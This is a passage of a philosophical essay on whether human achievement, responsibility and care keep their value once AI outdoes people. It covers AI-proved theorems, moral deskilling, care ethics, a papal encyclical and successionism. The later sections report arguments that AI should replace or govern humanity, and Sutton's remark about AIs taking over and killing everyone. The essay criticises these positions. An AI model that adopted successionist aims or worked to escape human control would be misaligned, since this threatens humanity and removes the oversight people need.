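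It is becoming possible, however, to check a proof without understanding it. OpenAI announced in October that a model had put Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, on a firm mathematical footing. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists accepted the result in November after confirming that the Lean code corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. They later released the manuscript, and Peter Woit, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, rejects admirers' claim that it solves half of the official prize problem. If the physicists are right, they have gained useful knowledge by establishing that the result is true, but they cannot yet explain why it is true, which is mainly what many mathematicians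 want from a proof.

People can also take a machine's result further. Quanta Magazine reports that, within weeks, human mathematicians substantially improved an AI proof on a question posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. People who build on a machine's work can still achieve a great deal, as long as machines don't make the next advance first.

### What mathematicians said they had lost

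The website Proofs and Prompts gathered more than a hundred signed reactions to the release within days. Contributors chose to write in, and the site's hosts asked for gut feelings, so the reactions are better evidence of what mathematicians care about than of how they will feel in a year.

Some mathematicians describe almost exactly the loss that tempted Lederman. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), an opinion column, quotes Matt Zaremsky, who had worked with others on the Boone–Higman conjecture for four years. He compared the work to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, until a company blasted the site with dynamite and handed over the bones. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, said that the model had solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public.

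Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, said she grieved less for the answer to her problem than for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on it. The Fields medallist Terence Tao said that you can't unhear a spoiler.

These complaints are relevant to the most common reply to Lederman's argument, which is that doing something can be valuable even if you aren't the first to do it. The reply is correct, and Chu would presumably agree, since she wasn't asking to be first. But a published answer can spoil the work itself as well as the chance to be first. Even if she refused to read the proof, she would find it hard to avoid hearing about it from colleagues, and she would still know that the question she was working on had been answered.

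Some of the distress had a more practical cause. Chu had to rewrite a grant proposal that was due the following week, and Tristan Humbert, who was applying for postdoctoral jobs, spent the morning redrafting a research plan. Mathematicians earn their living by proving new results. Universities and funders could in principle pay them to understand old ones instead, but that would not help everyone equally. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that experts expect the upheaval to hurt graduate students most. Students have yet to prove any theorems of their own, while Duminil-Copin's past theorems remain his achievements whatever a machine does next.

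Other mathematicians were thrilled. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had considered the zeta result "complete science fiction", and Infobae quotes Michael Douglas of Harvard as speaking of "a new era". If mathematics is valuable because it reveals what is true, they are right to celebrate.

There would be less to celebrate if people could not follow the proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them had a stranger sent them. Lederman feared that knowledge would become too alien in this way for people to feel part of it. Bad writing is partly to blame here, though, and a later model may write better. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is confident that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in these papers once they understood them. He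 sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but notes that it won't persuade anyone who is happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

### Games as achievements

Mathematicians could also go on proving theorems without looking up the answers. The philosopher Bernard Suits imagined someone like this in *The Grasshopper* (1978). In his utopia, machines supply every need and scientists have solved every problem, but William Seeker works on the old problems anyway, much as people do crosswords without turning to the solution. Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, so Seeker is playing a game, even if it looks like serious work.

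Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects", because the definition also fits Scott's and Amundsen's journeys to the Pole. Danaher builds on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), arguing that work is bad for most people most of the time, that society should hasten the end of work, and that games could then give people the skill and achievement they now look for in jobs.

Danaher himself held, with Nyholm, that arbitrary difficulty earns no credit. Games can still pass this test because their obstacles have a point within the game, even though nobody needs them otherwise. A runner who puts gravel in her shoes deserves no extra praise, but one who runs the distance when she could have taken the bus is doing what the race is for. Danaher and Nyholm also accept that Lee Sedol's Go titles showed an excellence worth praising, even if winning at Go is neither good nor bad for the world.

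So games offer real achievement and fall short only in the value of the outcome, because nobody else depends on it. A mathematician who took up Seeker's life might become absorbed again and regain some of her pride.

Jason Polak, a reader of Lederman's essay, objected that high-jump spectators care about the person who clears the bar, whereas in intellectual work people want the finished product. Lederman replied that this was his point, since people might come to value such work differently. Suits was less hopeful about his own utopia. At the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the utopians decide that lives spent on games are barely worth living. They persuade themselves that the solved problems need solving again, and finally outlaw the machines.

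### Good outcomes without authors

A mathematician who loses credit for a proof is the person who suffers most from the loss. In *The rise of the robots and the crisis of moral patiency* (2019), Danaher raises a related worry about moral life. A moral agent can act responsibly and answer for her actions, while a moral patient is someone others can benefit or harm. People are normally both, but Danaher argues that reliance on machines may leave them less able and less willing to act as agents. They would then mainly receive good outcomes rather than bring them about.

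Imagine that AI agents take over a town's food bank. They find everyone who is short of food, including people too proud to ask, and deliver what each family likes. The volunteers go home. Nobody in the town is hungry any more, but none of the residents helped to bring that about.

Lederman's charge of narcissism applies to any volunteer who regrets that agents have taken over her work because she misses being kind, since nobody should go hungry so that she can be kind. But after ten years the volunteers may also have stopped noticing when a neighbour is in trouble, and the neighbour will need them to notice if the agents fail or if his trouble is a kind the agents were never told to look for.

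In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor treats moral judgement as a set of skills that people develop through practice and need for wisdom and good character. Industrial machines made the practical knowledge of machinists and artisans less valuable. Vallor suggests that newer technologies could do something similar to moral skills, and discusses automated weapons, new media and social robots. A son who looks after his frail mother, for example, gradually learns when to insist that she eat and when to leave her alone. If a robot looks after her from the start, he may never learn this, and would then be a poor judge of whether the robot cares for her well.

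People couldn't safely lose their moral skills even if machines had better ones, because they would need some judgement of their own to know whether to trust the machines. Still, the loss isn't inevitable. Vallor thinks the same technologies could teach people new moral skills, although she doubts that markets and culture are pushing them that way. A robot that did the lifting and washing might give a son caring for his mother more time to learn what she wanted.

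### Taking part in decisions

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that taking part matters because well-being consists mainly in engaging successfully with valuable pursuits, which nobody can do passively. If well-being were simply a pleasant state, a government could provide it by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. He therefore doubts that a universal basic income could compensate people for lost work, unless most of them could find the same fulfilment in activities such as art, friendship, play or religion. Danaher's games could be one such activity, if enough people found them fulfilling.

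Tasioulas doesn't think people need to take part in everything. For a cancer diagnosis, accuracy may be all that matters, and a patient has little reason to care whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. He considers criminal sentencing different. A robot judge might be less biased than a human one, but it doesn't share in human solidarity, and nobody can hold it accountable as they can a human judge. Being sentenced by it would lose some of the reciprocity between fellow citizens.

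He also points out that many choices involve values with no common measure, so that several options are reasonable and none is best. People express and develop their characters by making such choices themselves. The choice between keeping a branch library open and running more buses is plausibly one of them. If so, there is no best answer for the town's AI agents to find, and the residents could take the decision back without making it any worse.

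Sentencing is a harder case because, if human judges are more biased than software, some defendants will spend extra months in prison to preserve a valuable relationship between citizens. A defendant might reasonably prefer the machine. Tasioulas offers no rule for weighing that relationship against the extra time in prison. A court could let software recommend a sentence while a judge makes the decision and is accountable for it, but that would preserve the relationship only if the judge knew enough to overrule the software and sometimes did.

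Kai Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that people would still have reason to keep learning however good AI becomes. Yao imagines AI that carries out every specified task flawlessly but has no authority to decide which purposes to pursue or who must answer for the result. People would still have to set goals, ask for reasons, contest decisions, refuse or revise arrangements that harm them, and take part in shared practices. An accurate traffic model, for instance, cannot settle whether a city should put pedestrian safety ahead of traffic flow. Yao warns that people could lose these abilities while everything appears to improve, because they lose a chance to practise them each time they successfully delegate a task to AI.

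Yao reaches this conclusion partly by assuming that the councillor's AI agents are also better than she is at choosing goals. But giving better advice does not give an adviser the right to decide. A wise neighbour may know how a family should spend its money, but the family is still entitled to ignore him. People who want to keep the right to decide have to learn enough to use it.

This gives them a stronger reason to study some things than others. Yao accepts that no society can require everyone to master everything, and asks that ordinary people, professionals and public bodies share the ability to question and object. A resident who learns how her town's budget works may one day need to challenge it. She is much less likely to need to challenge a theorem about the zeros of the zeta function, and if she studies one, it is probably because she wants to understand it.

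## Arguments that care for others sustains human values

Achievement and responsibility both depend on what a person gets done, so machines that do more can leave people with less of either. People who are calmer about an AI-centred future often argue instead that things matter to people because people care about them, and that caring has never required being the strongest or the cleverest. Parents don't love a child less when she surpasses them at everything. If human values grow out of care, people could keep the source of those values even if machines became far more capable than they are.

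This fits how many people see their own lives. *The Social Science of Caregiving* (Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik, 2025) calls looking after close relatives one of the most meaningful and most difficult things that most people ever do. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, says in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Care as a Distinct Intelligence* that most people asked to name the most meaningful thing in their lives would mention taking care of children, parents, friends or spouses. That is a generalisation, not a survey result, but it seems unlikely that many people would instead mention humans being the most capable species on the planet.

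Suppose an old man can no longer wash or dress himself, and an AI carer does every task better than his daughter can. It lifts him without hurting him, never forgets a tablet and detects an infection before he feels ill. It also asks him better questions about his years at sea. His daughter used to do all this, clumsily and with love. According to the care reply, she has lost some chores but kept what mattered, because her father is as important to her as ever, though a critic will suspect that she may lose more over time.

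### How caring makes things matter

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1988) that a thing becomes important to a person when she cares about it. Caring is more than wanting, since a person may want an ice cream and forget it by the evening, but if she cares about a friend, she keeps his interests in view for years, feels his setbacks as her own and wants to go on caring. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), Frankfurt wrote that his children were specially valuable to him because he loved them, not the other way round.

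None of this involves a comparison with anyone else. The father matters to his daughter whether or not she is the best person to look after him. But Frankfurt's account needs a supplement, much as Richard Taylor's did, because care can explain how something comes to matter to a person without showing that it deserves to. Frankfurt accepted that a man might care a great deal about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement. His caring would make the cracks important to him, but Frankfurt thought this would be a mistake, because they aren't worth caring about.

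In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher of education Nel Noddings argued that care is a relation between two people and not just a feeling in one of them. The carer gives the other person her full attention and puts her energy into what he needs. He completes the relation by receiving her care and responding to it, perhaps only with a smile. So the weaker person also contributes. The old man can give his daughter very little practical help, but there would be no caring relation without his response. Some devotion does not count as care on this account. The relation is failing if the daughter works hard to tidy his room while he longs for her to sit down and talk.

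Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, traces such devotion to mammal mothers, whom evolution has equipped to put their young first even though they lose the calories that go into milk. Similar mechanisms came to support other bonds. For example, much the same genes and hormones help prairie vole fathers look after their mates and young. Human fathers, grandparents and unrelated adults undergo similar bodily changes when they actively care for a baby. Gopnik concludes that people come to love others by caring for them, rather than the other way round.

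She contrasts care with a contract, in which each side trades for what it wants and one supplier is as good as another. A carer takes on someone else's interests without asking for a return. The political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter (2023) gives the example of grown children. Society may expect them to repay their parents' care, but a child who saw this only as a bargain would have no reason to keep it once she had received her share. A daughter who cares for her parents out of love isn't repaying a debt, and she can't hire someone else to love them for her.

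Gopnik adds that a carer nearly always has abilities or resources that the other person lacks, and must use them without taking over that person's life. A good parent helps a child who can't make decisions become someone who can. In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Christian (2025) applies this standard to machines, using E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) as a warning. In the story, people live alone in small rooms while a Machine feeds them, treats their illnesses and connects their calls. According to the Machine's manual, the duties of parents "cease at the moment of birth". When Kuno, a grown man, begs his mother to visit him in person, she comes only briefly and has little sympathy for him. Christian thinks the people in the story have lost the ability to support one another because the Machine meets so many of their needs automatically.

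Christian concludes that true care must leave people able to care for each other and, where possible, to do without care. The old man will not become independent again, but he thinks late-life care can keep something of that spirit. Even in a hospice, a carer can help someone prepare for an experience that is their own.

Christian also describes how AI developers have moved partway towards this idea of care. They used to define a machine's goal as a numerical score. Later they built systems that inferred a person's goal from his behaviour, and then systems that learned from people's choices between two outputs. A machine that adopts someone's goals is more like a carer than one that maximises a score. But a system that learned only from the old man's behaviour would keep pouring whisky for as long as he reached for it. Carers sometimes refuse because of what a person would want on reflection,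 or because of what is good for him. Christian treats the basis for such refusals as an open question.

### Enfeeblement as a loss of care

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that as machines take over more work, people could gradually lose the knowledge they need to maintain their civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". He called this long-term danger enfeeblement, and his remedy was a culture that prized autonomy, agency and ability.

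In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, the Berkeley philosopher Rousse (2026) argues that Russell misjudged what is most at risk. Passengers who had forgotten how to run the ship might still have friendships, quarrels and causes, but Rousse fears that they would lose these too, and that less and less would matter to them. He regards care as a set of skills that people must keep practising, and describes four that AI could either weaken or support.

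Receptivity is the capacity to be struck by something before working out whether it is useful, as people are when they fall in love. Rousse thinks dating apps and online shops work against it by arranging the options in advance and removing every difficulty. If the old man's AI carer sends his daughter a cheerful summary each evening, she may stop looking closely at him and never notice that he no longer plays his records. A carer designed to support receptivity would report any danger to his health but leave her plenty to find out by visiting.

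People also need to put a vague concern into words that they can share and act on. Rousse calls this linguistic articulation. He borrows an example from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who described how the phrase "sexual harassment" helped women recognise a common mistreatment at work and organise against it. If the daughter feels uneasy about her father and asks an AI model to write to her brother about it, she may send a graceful letter without discovering what was troubling her. A model that asked her questions until she found her own words would serve her better.

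The third skill is commitment under uncertainty. Rousse borrows Frankfurt's example of Martin Luther, who declared that he could do no other than take his stand. The daughter needs a little of that resolve if she is thinking of moving back to her father's town. Nobody can tell her whether she will be glad she went, partly because living there will change what she cares about. Software that always recommended the safest option could leave her less able to take such a risk. Software could instead help her see what is at stake, and later help her reconsider her plan without treating it as binding.

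Finally, people who care about the same thing have to coordinate by making requests and promises, and by repairing the damage when someone lets the others down. If AI agents arrange which of the old man's children visits on which day, the rota may be perfect without the children having asked each other for anything. Rousse expects trust to weaken when people stop practising these exchanges. An agent could instead remind the brother that he had promised to come on Sunday, and leave him to ring his sister and apologise if he couldn't.

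Rousse's argument is philosophical, and he does not measure whether people lose these skills. Some of the losses he predicts might not happen. A daughter who no longer has to argue about the rota may have more patience for her father. It is also hard to know which difficulties a designer should preserve. In Ray Bradbury's *The Veldt* (1950), which Christian discusses, an automated house does everything for a family. The father removes its picture-painting machine so that his son will learn to paint, and the boy replies that he only wants to "look and listen and smell". The father may be right, but a company would need a better justification than he does to withhold help from adults to improve their characters.

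Care may be a better foundation for human values than superiority is. But if Rousse is right about the skills, people could lose their care for others through the same reliance on machines that critics already fear.

### Pope Leo XIV on limits and compassion

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a papal teaching letter on AI, gives a religious version of the reply. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, on the condition of industrial workers. Catholics believe that God made human beings in his own image, which gives every person a dignity that doesn't depend on performance, so a machine could not threaten that dignity by performing better.

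Leo judges a civilisation by the care it offers rather than by its power. He also defends human limits against transhumanists, who hope technology will remove them. In his view, illness, failure and ageing make room for compassion. This would be a very weak defence of illness, but it is more persuasive as a point about dependence. A person who needed nothing from anyone would have little reason to ask for help, and might never learn what it is like to receive it.

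Leo denies that AI systems can take part in this. He writes that they have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love or friendship means. He worries less that people will mistake a machine for a person than that they will gradually lose the desire for human connection. Rousse has a similar fear.

In *Idols of the Valley*, published in The New Atlantis, Yuval Levin admires Leo's moral teaching but finds his account of AI "too narrow and dismissive". Leo lists what AI systems are not, while admitting that he can't define AI and that even its designers understand only part of how it works. Levin shares Leo's intuitions but asks how he can be so confident. The point has some force. In *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, Su (2026) reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped present the encyclical at the Vatican and said there that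 researchers were finding functional equivalents of human emotions in advanced models. A functional equivalent need not involve any feeling, but the question is less settled than Leo suggests.

The care reply does not depend on his answer. If the robot did feel something for the old man, two beings would care about him, and his daughter's love would be worth no less, just as it would be worth no less if he remarried. Anyone who argues that human care is valuable because machines feel nothing risks losing the argument if machines turn out to have feelings.

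Levin wishes Leo had said more about idolatry. An idol, in Levin's description, offers the benefits of a good life without the work that forms a person's mind, heart and soul, and AI can offer the same shortcut. Su makes a similar point using Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, who held that people acquire virtues by repeated action and lose them through disuse. She argues that people could lose the ability to love, among other things, if AI left them fewer occasions to exercise it. This danger, like the one Rousse describes, does not depend on whether machines have feelings.

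### Caring about the wrong things

Rousse concedes that care in his sense is morally neutral. Drug cartel members care about their operation, which gives their lives direction just as medical relief work does for the staff of Médecins Sans Frontières. Gopnik adds that even love for one's family can turn into indifference or hostility towards outsiders. If care sustains cruel values as readily as kind ones, it seems a poor foundation for human values.

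The daughter could go wrong in less dramatic ways. She might insist on lifting her father herself, even after dropping him twice, because she cares about being the one who does it. She might demand so much of a shared nurse's time that other patients go without. In both cases she cares intensely, and more of the same kind of care would make things worse.

Rousse answers that care becomes ethical only within the limits of accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and non-domination. A person who cares responsibly has to answer to others who have a claim on her. This would stop the daughter from overriding her father's wishes or ignoring the other patients. But these limits don't come from care itself, so care is only part of the foundation. Gopnik similarly recommends starting from the moral intuitions that evolution gave people and revising them on reflection.

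People also have to extend their concern to those they will never meet. Gopnik cites the Confucian philosopher Mengzi, who held that morality begins with feelings for one's own family and that the difficulty is expanding them to the scale of a state. In an interview with Social Science Space, she extends the idea of care to people on the other side of the planet, the natural world and non-human animals. People do care in these wider ways, but such care doesn't follow automatically from loving their families.

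The objection therefore refutes the claim that anyone who cares has good values. It does not refute the more modest claim that nothing would matter to people who cared about nothing, and that people can care without being superior to anyone. This is compatible with Susan Wolf's view that meaning requires both love and a worthy object, since the old man is plainly a worthy object.

### When nobody needs rescuing

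In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky doubts that rescuing others can be a lasting source of meaning, because successful rescuers run out of people to rescue. The same problem threatens the argument from care if care means relieving need, since people would have nothing to care for once machines had relieved every need.

The AI carer has brought the daughter close to that position, because her father is now clean, well fed and free of pain. If she saw her role as rescuing him from hunger and discomfort, the AI carer now fills it.

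But much of what people do for those they love doesn't involve rescuing them. A mother who teaches her son to cook isn't saving him from anything, and she still cares about him once he can cook. The daughter can still ask her father about her grandmother, make peace with him over an old quarrel, or sit with him for an afternoon when neither has much to say. Rousse holds that as long as a person cares about something, there is always more to do for it. This makes caring different from solving a problem, which ends once the problem is solved.

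Rousse's point helps only if some of the extra work is left for the daughter, and a machine might do that work too, and do it better. But she can still take part in the relationship herself. Her father may want to reconcile with her, and no one else can do that in her place. He is like Ben in Bostrom's example, who wants Ann herself to do something for him.

The wish to help also seems more basic than the habits of a working society. Christian cites experiments by the psychologist Felix Warneken, who found that eighteen-month-old children will spontaneously help an adult who is reaching for an object or trying to open a door with his hands full. They do this years before they can pass a standard test of whether they understand what someone else believes. Children that young have never held a job, so the impulse can't simply come from employment. Christian suspects that an outlet for this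 impulse is one of the few things Forster's Machine and Bradbury's house cannot provide.

So Yudkowsky's doubt does apply to people who care for others by rescuing them. An emergency nurse, or a volunteer at the food bank in the previous section, may have no other relationship with the people she helps. If machines meet those people's needs, she can take up another kind of care but can't keep the one she had. The daughter is luckier because her relationship with her father was never based only on his needs.

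### When the machine is the better carer

A harder problem arises if the father benefits more from the robot's company than from hers, since the robot is always patient and she is sometimes tired and short with him. If she cares about his good, as she does on the reply's account, perhaps she should let the robot take her place.

For many people the alternative to a machine is no carer at all. Christian reports that in 2018 the Japanese government expected the country to be short of 370,000 carers by 2025. An old man with no family nearby has good reason to welcome a robot carer. Even a loving daughter would not insist on lifting her father herself if a machine could do it without hurting him.

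Some care, though, is valuable partly because of who gives it. Gopnik writes that in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, underpaid nursing home workers often said they stayed because they couldn't abandon a particular person, such as old Mr Smith. If he had learned that someone came to work for his sake, he would have known that he mattered to them. The daughter's soup may be worse than the robot's, but her father can learn from it that she thought of him on a busy day.

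This answer depends on what the father wants. If he prefers the robot's company, his daughter can't override that preference by appealing to the special value of her own company. She can still care about him, and may have to show it by visiting less. The argument from care does not show that anyone will want a particular person's care, and some people whose care is wanted now would find it no longer wanted in a world with excellent machines.

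The machine's design therefore matters. Christian's standard suggests that a machine that did every task superbly, but left father and daughter with less to do for each other, would not be the better carer. A good one might handle the lifting and the medicines, tell the daughter that her father had been asking after her, and leave the soup to her when he liked having it from her. She might then care for him better than she ever did alone. Gopnik observes that carers today often have to choose between paid work and the people they look after, because care takes both time and money. If machines did more of the paid work and families still had an income, more people could spend time caring for each other.

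Symons and Abumusab, philosophers at the University of Kansas, point to harms that a study of one family would miss. In *Social Agency for Artifacts* (2024), they argue that a technology can damage social relations even when every user agrees to it and is satisfied. They ask, for instance, whether robot carers will change people's sense of responsibility towards the old. Each family in a town might reasonably leave most of a grandparent's care to a robot. The children would then rarely see anyone look after a grandparent, and might not think of it as something that people do.

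The same worry is stronger for Bostrom's case of machines that raise children better than parents do. The old man loved his daughter for decades before the robot arrived, so he has a reason to want her in particular. A newborn has no such history, so if an AI parent feeds and comforts her from the first day, she may want the machine the way other children want their mothers. Her parents may also love her less, if Gopnik is right that people come to love those they look after. In Bradbury's story, a psychologist tells the parents that they have let the house replace them in their children's affections.

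An AI parent could in principle meet Christian's standard by raising a child who was independent and cared about other people, and it would then be hard to say that the child had missed anything she needed. But her parents would have lost one of the most meaningful relationships open to them, and pointing out that only they were her real parents would not restore it. The argument from care is stronger for people who already love one another than for generations who might never come to do so.

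### Care without power

Suppose the company that runs the AI carer decides to save money by sedating its clients in the afternoons. The daughter is horrified when she notices that her father is drowsy. She can't change the robot's settings, the company doesn't answer her letters, and no other carer is available. Although she loves her father as much as anyone could, she can't protect him.

Gopnik's own account shows why this objection is serious. She describes carers as having abilities or resources that the other person lacks, along with some responsibility for that person and authority over them. The daughter still has the responsibility but no longer has the authority. Defenders of care can't reasonably say that this loss of power doesn't matter, because much of caring consists in keeping someone safe.

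A daughter may not need to be more powerful than an AI carer to protect her father, since people who are far from dominant often protect one another with the help of laws and allies. Today she can't perform his heart operation, but she can ask for a second opinion, complain to a regulator or help him move to another hospital. She would be in a similar position with the AI carer if she could inspect its records, appeal against its decisions and dismiss it.

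These protections work only if courts, regulators and companies respond to people like her. That requires collective agency, because people must be able to change rules that fail. A daughter in the world of Forster's story would have no one to appeal to, since Kuno complains that people built the Machine to do their will and "cannot make it do our will now".

The machines themselves might also protect people. Christian imagines AI systems eventually caring for humanity as a whole, once they are more capable than humans. People would then be in the old man's position. His life can still be worth living, but his safety depends on his carer's good will and on whether anyone else can step in. If nobody could step in for humanity, people would have to be very sure of the machines' good will before accepting the arrangement.

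### How much agency care requires

The care reply shows that meaning does not depend on human dominance. The daughter was never the best carer, and her father mattered to her regardless of how capable humans were compared with other beings. A critic who regrets only that humans would no longer be the most capable beings has not shown that the daughter would lose anything.

Agency is harder to remove. Even Frankfurt thought that a person who cares about something guides her conduct by it, and she has little conduct left to guide if she can't act. If caring is only an attitude, she could have it without any agency. She could love her father from a prison cell, for example, but few people would call that a flourishing life.

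Rousse's account ties care more closely to agency, since noticing, finding words, making commitments and keeping promises are all things that a person does. Someone who practises these skills forms aims and acts on them, and when her father is glad that she came, she has made a difference. A defender of care can reasonably say that this small-scale agency is enough for a meaningful life, but not that such a life needs no agency.

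History gives some support to the idea that people could keep this small-scale agency after losing their say over the wider society. Most parents who ever lived had no vote and no influence over their rulers, and many found great meaning in their families. But enslaved parents also loved their children, and their owners could sell those children at any time.

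## Whether humans should come first among other minds

Anyone who says that human values rest on care rather than superiority must say how far that care should extend. If the old man's AI carer turned out to have feelings, it would have moral standing too. Successionists go much further, and think that humanity should make way for machines if machines come to matter more than people.

People easily confuse whose interests count with who should be in control. A farmer who becomes convinced that his pigs' suffering matters has good reason to give them straw and more room, but no reason to let them run the farm.

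### Four positions

Most people who argue about humanity's place among other minds hold something close to one of four views:

- AI may replace humanity. Successionists hold this view, and they include Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, and Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher.
- Humans and other minds should share the future as equals. Matthew Barnett, who compares humans to an aristocracy, would welcome AI systems as partners with legal rights. The philosopher Jeff Sebo is close to this view, because he denies that human interests always take priority.
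- Humans may favour their own kind without ruling others. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery and the late British philosopher Bernard Williams both defend a preference for humans that doesn't depend on humans being better than anyone else.
- Humans must stay in charge. Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, says in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that he wants AI to be "just a tool for us".

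In *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander distinguishes successionism from "handoverism", the view that people should put their own interests first but that trustworthy AI might serve those interests best by governing. He rejects successionism and finds handoverism plausible.

### The case for a successor

The best-known statement of successionism came in an argument between Page and his friend Elon Musk at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015. Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future, and Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. Alexander quotes this exchange from Business Insider in an earlier essay, *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). According to a New York Times account, Page expected that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win.

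Page's prediction depends on an ambiguity in the word "best", which can mean most competitive or most valuable. A mind that wins a competition for resources has shown that it is good at getting resources, but that doesn't make it more valuable. Gardeners, for example, prefer roses to bindweed even though bindweed often outcompetes them.

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a method in which software learns from rewards), asked an audience to consider whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. He called it "kind of arrogant" to think that the human form should last for ever. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he also says that AI succeeding humans is inevitable and that people should not resist it. But a person can accept that humanity won't last for ever and still object to anyone killing the people who are alive now. And if succession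 were inevitable, people would have reason to prepare for it rather than welcome it.

Faggella makes a more careful argument. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel, who attended for Vox, reports that he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. The flame may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. If AI could carry it much further than people can, and have experiences of bliss and kinds of moral value that people can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

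Many people could accept everything in this argument except the conclusion. If consciousness is precious, it is good that more of it should exist, perhaps in forms very unlike the human one. But humans don't have to disappear for conscious machines to exist. Faggella has given a reason to create such machines, and he needs a separate reason why humans should then disappear.

Samuel agreed to name only the keynote speakers, but she reports that a researcher from a major AI company told her he didn't mind if humans failed to survive. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in machines that had learned from human writing. This is little comfort, because an author would probably rather go on living than be remembered through her books.

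It is hard to tell how many people agree with him. Samuel says successionism is no longer a fringe view, and that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since Carson attended in order to disagree. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, writes that successionism doesn't seem to be a common position in San Francisco, although she has overheard people defend it.

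Even Musk may have changed his mind. In October 2026 he described spreading superintelligence to the stars as "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took Musk to mean that machines should replace people. The metaphor suggests this, although Musk didn't say what should happen to people afterwards.

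*The Memetics of AI Successionism* proposes a reason such ideas attract people who build AI. These people may fear that their work is dangerous and still want to see themselves as heroes. If they believe humanity's replacement would be good, they can stop worrying. This may be true of some successionists, but people can believe something for comfort and still be right, so their arguments still need to be answered.

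### What is wrong with speciesism

Page took his accusation from the debate about animals. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. If a pig and a child are in equally bad pain, the child's species doesn't make her pain matter more, just as her race or sex wouldn't. Greater intelligence doesn't seem to explain why humans would matter more, since a newborn baby is less intelligent than an adult pig and hardly anyone thinks the baby matters less.

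Under Singer's principle, if an AI system can suffer, it makes no moral difference that its mind runs on silicon. The principle doesn't require equal treatment, though, because beings have different interests. A pig, for example, has no interest in voting. Singer also thinks it is generally worse to kill a being who has hopes and plans for the future, as most people do. So Page could appeal to Singer against someone who would ignore a machine's suffering, but the principle alone wouldn't justify letting the machine replace anyone.

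To reach that conclusion, a successionist has to add something like utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much well-being as possible, no matter whose it is. Singer is a utilitarian. In *why i am not a successionist*, Panickssery accepts that utilitarians should be willing to let an AI replace humanity if that really maximised value.

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", which gets so much more well-being than others do from everything it consumes that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. Nozick thought that such cases counted against utilitarianism. The philosopher Frank Hong argues that the monster is no longer merely a thought experiment. He takes it as settled that sacrificing all of humanity to such beings would be wrong, even if total well-being increased. He asks whether people should create them, and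 how much people would owe them if they existed.

A utilitarian may answer that Hong's starting point is the prejudice in dispute. But people can refuse to feed the monster without being speciesists. Suppose the monster were a man who enjoyed every meal a million times as much as anyone else. Most people would still think it wrong to starve a city to feed him. They object to sacrificing some individuals for the greater enjoyment of others, whatever species those individuals belong to.

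### Favouring one's own kind

Williams gave a different answer from Singer's in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, three years after his death. He denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important. Humans are important to humans, and he thought they needed no further justification for caring about one another. Someone who pulls a stranger out of a river can explain herself by saying that he was a human being. Racists, by contrast, rarely think a person's colour is reason enough, and they usually add false claims about intelligence or character.

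Williams then imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans. A person who trusted impartial reasoning completely might have to help them. Williams thought the proper question to ask that person was which side they were on.

Alexander describes a similar case in *Should The Future Be Human?*, but his aliens want to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. He expects that even Page would support the humans, although the aliens are more advanced and presumably conscious. He explains this by appealing to rights to life, liberty and property. He argues that humans who resist the aliens are not being speciesist, just as Native Americans who didn't want English colonists to wipe them out were not being racist.

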